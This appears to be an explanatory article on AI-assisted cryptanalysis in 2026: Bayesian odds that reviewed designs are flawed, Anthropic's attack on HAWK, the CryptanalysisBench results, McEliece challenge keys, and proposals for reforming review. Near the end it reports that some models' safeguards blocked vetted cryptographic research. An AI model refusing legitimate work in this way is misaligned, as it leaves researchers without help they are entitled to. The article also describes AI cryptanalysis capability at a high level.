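| Chance that a survivor is flawed | 90/790, or 11% | 210/910, or 23% |

Bayes' theorem gives the probability that a design is flawed after it survives review. If p is the share of designs that are flawed and d is the chance that review detects the flaw in a flawed design, that probability is p(1 − d)/(1 − pd). When d is zero, it equals p, because surviving a review that can't detect flaws provides no information.

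Time affects the formula only through d, which depends on how much skilled work people do in that time. If specialists have a 30 percent chance of finding a given flaw in each year of review, their total chance after three and a half years, the period HAWK had been public, is 71 percent. If the yearly chance is only 10 percent because few of them work on the relevant assumption, the total over the same period is 31 percent. These totals almost exactly match the two columns of the table.

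HAWK was probably closer to the second column. Cryptographers have worked on finding short vectors in lattices for decades, but only a few groups had published on module-LIP in HAWK's number system. NIST had twice asked for more analysis of HAWK's assumptions.

The yearly calculation is also too optimistic because it treats each year of review as independent. Specialists read the same papers and try related methods, so they tend to miss the same things. Earlier work on module-LIP, for example, had relied on complex conjugation and had not used the sign change. If half of all flaws lie outside the methods that specialists use, about 18 percent of survivors remain flawed even after unlimited review of the same kind.

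A different kind of reviewer is valuable for the same reason. If an AI search would catch half of the 210 flawed schemes among the 910 that survived the weaker review, a scheme in which it finds nothing has a 13 percent chance of being flawed (105/805), down from 23 percent. Outsiders can make this adjustment only if they hear about unsuccessful searches, which researchers have less reason to publish than successful ones.

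### Did the process work?

Anthropic describes the HAWK attack as cryptography research "working as intended", because NIST's competition exists to find weaknesses before anyone deploys a scheme. In December 2025, NIST encouraged attacks on the candidates and searches for errors in their specifications and proofs (Liu, 2025, *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*). It added that earlier attacks had helped correct mistakes in schemes it later standardized. The timing also supports Anthropic's view, since two weaker attacks on HAWK appeared within the same two weeks, years before any standard.

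This defense works better for HAWK than for the schemes that passed. Catching one flawed design late shows that the competition can catch flaws, but also that two rounds of review can miss them. NIST chose ML-KEM, ML-DSA and Falcon through the same kind of review, before AI models could contribute much. The search that found the strongest attack happened because a company decided to spend about $100,000 on one candidate, not because NIST arranged it. Anthropic itself says that many ciphers in use have received less scrutiny than they deserve and may have weaknesses that models will soon find.

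Matthew Green's doubts go further. He thinks too few people have studied even RSA for anyone to be certain it is secure. In the example's terms, he believes d is lower for public-key cryptography than its age suggests. He is more confident about symmetric ciphers such as AES, in which both sides share one key. Their designers can make the structure as messy as they like, while a public-key scheme needs a tidy mathematical problem with a hidden shortcut for the keyholder, and people have found only a handful of these. RSA's long and wide use may ease this doubt, because it has given many capable people reason to attack the scheme. But some of them would have kept a success secret, so the public record is weaker evidence than it looks.

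Cong Ling took the most dramatic view. In the forum letter that Saarinen reproduces, Ling wrote that "AI has beaten humans at cryptanalysis" and concluded from the experience that humans make mistakes and are slower than AI. Ling could imagine a worst case in which AI breaks every system people have designed.

HAWK alone is thin support for that, since Mureau and Pellet-Mary were only two days behind Anthropic, though with a weaker attack.

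Léo Ducas says people had already supplied the direction, which he considers the harder part. He also told Leiden University that mathematics needs constant maintenance (classifying, unifying and comparing results), and that AI has not yet inherited the research culture of doing this diligently.

Ducas is persuasive about HAWK, but one case can't settle whether AI always needs such a lead.

### Was HAWK an isolated case?

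*CryptanalysisBench* is the broadest test so far. Fluri and colleagues, three of whom work at Anthropic, gave five AI models the source code of each scheme and two hours to produce a working attack. A separate program then ran the attack against fresh keys, so a model could not succeed with a plausible but wrong argument.

The five main models each broke between 32 and 42 of the 49 schemes with known practical breaks, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 broke the most. Results rose steeply across other Claude models, from none for Haiku 4.5 to nine for Sonnet 4.5 and 30 for Opus 4.6. For each of the five main models, about 78 percent of the successful attacks exploited the scheme's design, and the rest exploited mistakes in the code. These results don't prove that the models can find new attacks, because the known ones may have been in their training data.

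The other 142 schemes had no known practical attack, apart from four whose attacks were too slow for the first group. Here the models broke 14 at full strength, for quite different reasons:

| Reason for the break | Schemes |
|---|---|
| Flaw in the design | 2 |
| Gap in the specification | 2 |
| Mistake in the reference code | 10 |

The two design flaws are in SpoC, an encryption scheme from NIST's lightweight competition, and KINDI, a key-agreement scheme from the first post-quantum competition. Two models independently recovered the full 128-bit key of unmodified SpoC. For KINDI, Mythos 5 recovered the secret key and found a false lemma in the designers' published security proof. Fluri and colleagues know of no earlier report of either flaw.

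These results count somewhat against Ducas's view, because the models could not have learned where to look from any published paper. But neither scheme became a standard, and the mistake in KINDI was a familiar one. The results fit the Bayesian account well, because the models succeeded most clearly on designs that experts had stopped studying.

A test with AIMer, a signature scheme that won South Korea's post-quantum competition, supports Ducas instead. In May 2026, after the training cutoffs of all the tested models, other researchers published an attack on AIMer's core for cases where someone reuses the same secret many times. The task is harder when the attacker sees fewer outputs. Fluri and colleagues gave six models this problem at five levels of difficulty. Four of the six solved one or more of the three easier levels, all with elementary methods, and none solved the two hardest. No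 model rediscovered the more powerful technique at the center of the May paper.

The models were often short of time rather than ideas. When Fluri and colleagues gave Mythos 5 sixteen hours instead of two, it broke 47 of the 49 schemes in the first group, including SIKE, where the known attack took it 8.9 hours. It also broke nine more full-strength schemes in the second group, but mostly through mistakes in their code. These results predate the November lattice results, which came from stronger, unreleased models.

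Saarinen's own project concerned McEliece, an encryption system from 1978 that hides its secret in an error-correcting code. The Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates had published a series of McEliece challenges in 2023, each labeled with the exponent of the work that a simple brute-force search would need. The hardest one that anybody solved before the deadline in May 2024 was number 83. With AI help, Saarinen extended a recent attack by another researcher and recovered the keys for five more:

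| Challenge | Time | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| 129 | 4.5 hours | 28-processor server |
| 213 | 6.75 hours | 28-processor server |
| 240 | 3 minutes | 12-core laptop |
| 246 | 3 minutes | 12-core laptop |
| 252 | 6 minutes | 12-core laptop |

Saarinen published the keys, so anyone can check them. Under the institute's old rules, they would have earned $50,000. The labels are a poor guide to how long this attack takes, since the challenge with the highest number took six minutes and the one with the lowest took hours. The method works for particular parameters that the institute chose to encourage research, and it does not break Classic McEliece, the version that became an international standard in 2026.

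In September 2026 China's NGCC program, a competition for new cryptographic algorithms, published its first-round candidates. Ivezic (2026), in *NGCC Round 1*, counted 104 public findings in three days. An AI-assisted sweep found bugs in the candidates' code on the first day, and other researchers broke five designs outright on the second. Ivezic credits AI only with finding the bugs, so the five breaks may have been human work. Early failures are normal in such competitions, as the 32 percent figure for NIST's earlier ones suggests, but finding so many problems in three days is more striking.

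The attack on HAWK was one of several AI-assisted results in 2026, which spanned at least three branches of cryptography. It stands out because the others concern eliminated schemes, new submissions, coding mistakes or specially chosen parameters. Outside lattices, none of these results removed the security margin of a scheme that had already passed two rounds of review.

### How review could change

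According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate*, Saarinen argued on the pqc-forum that AI-assisted attacks should always come with a machine-checkable proof or a working demonstration on a scaled-down target. Researchers write such proofs in a language like Lean so that a computer can verify every step. Saarinen expects some conferences to require them whenever a proof is a paper's key contribution. He notes that some papers now run to 80 pages, including 50 pages of proofs in appendices that reviewers don't have to read.

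Such a rule would have caught some of these errors. A proof checker would have rejected KINDI's false lemma, and probably the flawed proofs behind HAWK's extra security claim. It would have missed the flaw in HAWK's original forgery assumption, where the proof was valid but relied on a problem that turned out to be easy. A proof checker confirms that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but people still have to judge whether the assumptions are true and whether the theorem covers what a user needs.

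Demonstrations on small targets can mislead because shrinking a scheme can introduce flaws that the original did not have. This sometimes happened when Fluri and colleagues used an AI model to help shrink many of their schemes, and each model they tested won eight or nine times by exploiting such a flaw. HAWK's designers avoided this problem by specifying HAWK-256 themselves, years before the attack. Other teams could also specify small versions of their schemes, so that attackers and reviewers have an agreed target.

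Daniel Apon proposed a community standard for judging AI-generated claims, because reviewers would otherwise be overwhelmed. It would be based on Scott Aaronson's list of ten signs that a claimed mathematical breakthrough is wrong. Such a list saves time by helping reviewers decide what to read first. It can't establish that an attack works, and a strict version might lead reviewers to reject a correct result that looks odd.

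The shortage of human checkers is already affecting the people who produce these results. Anthropic says its researchers are reaching the limits of their knowledge and have spent most of their time in recent months on verification. It expects academic cryptography to face the same problem as software security, where models find bugs faster than people can sort and fix them. Saarinen has models from different companies check one another's work because their training differs. That helps with routine errors, but models that have read the same papers may miss some of the same things.

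More searching would also cost money. At Anthropic's price of roughly $100,000 for the HAWK attack, searching once for an attack on each of the eight remaining candidates would cost $800,000, and doing so for all 40 first-round candidates would have cost $4 million. These are rough estimates, because $100,000 was the price of a successful search and nobody can say how long an unsuccessful one should continue.

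Access to the best models is harder to get. Fluri and colleagues could not test GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5 because the models' safeguards blocked the work, and they could use Mythos 5 only through their colleagues at Anthropic. GLM-5.2, the best downloadable model they tested, broke 32 of the 49 schemes in the first group, while Mythos 5 broke 42. In the second group, counting weakened versions, GLM-5.2 broke 24 schemes and Mythos 5 broke 61.

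Saarinen compares the restrictions to the US government's efforts in the 1990s to control the spread of cryptography, and wants powerful open models for mathematics and cryptography. The companies have good reason to be cautious, because a model that can test a candidate can also be used to attack a system in use, and replacing broken cryptography takes years. But blanket safeguards also stop designers from testing their schemes before submission, when flaws are easiest to fix. Giving vetted design teams and NIST's reviewers access to the restricted models would allow this testing without opening the models to everyone, though the companies would then decide who gets to check the standards.
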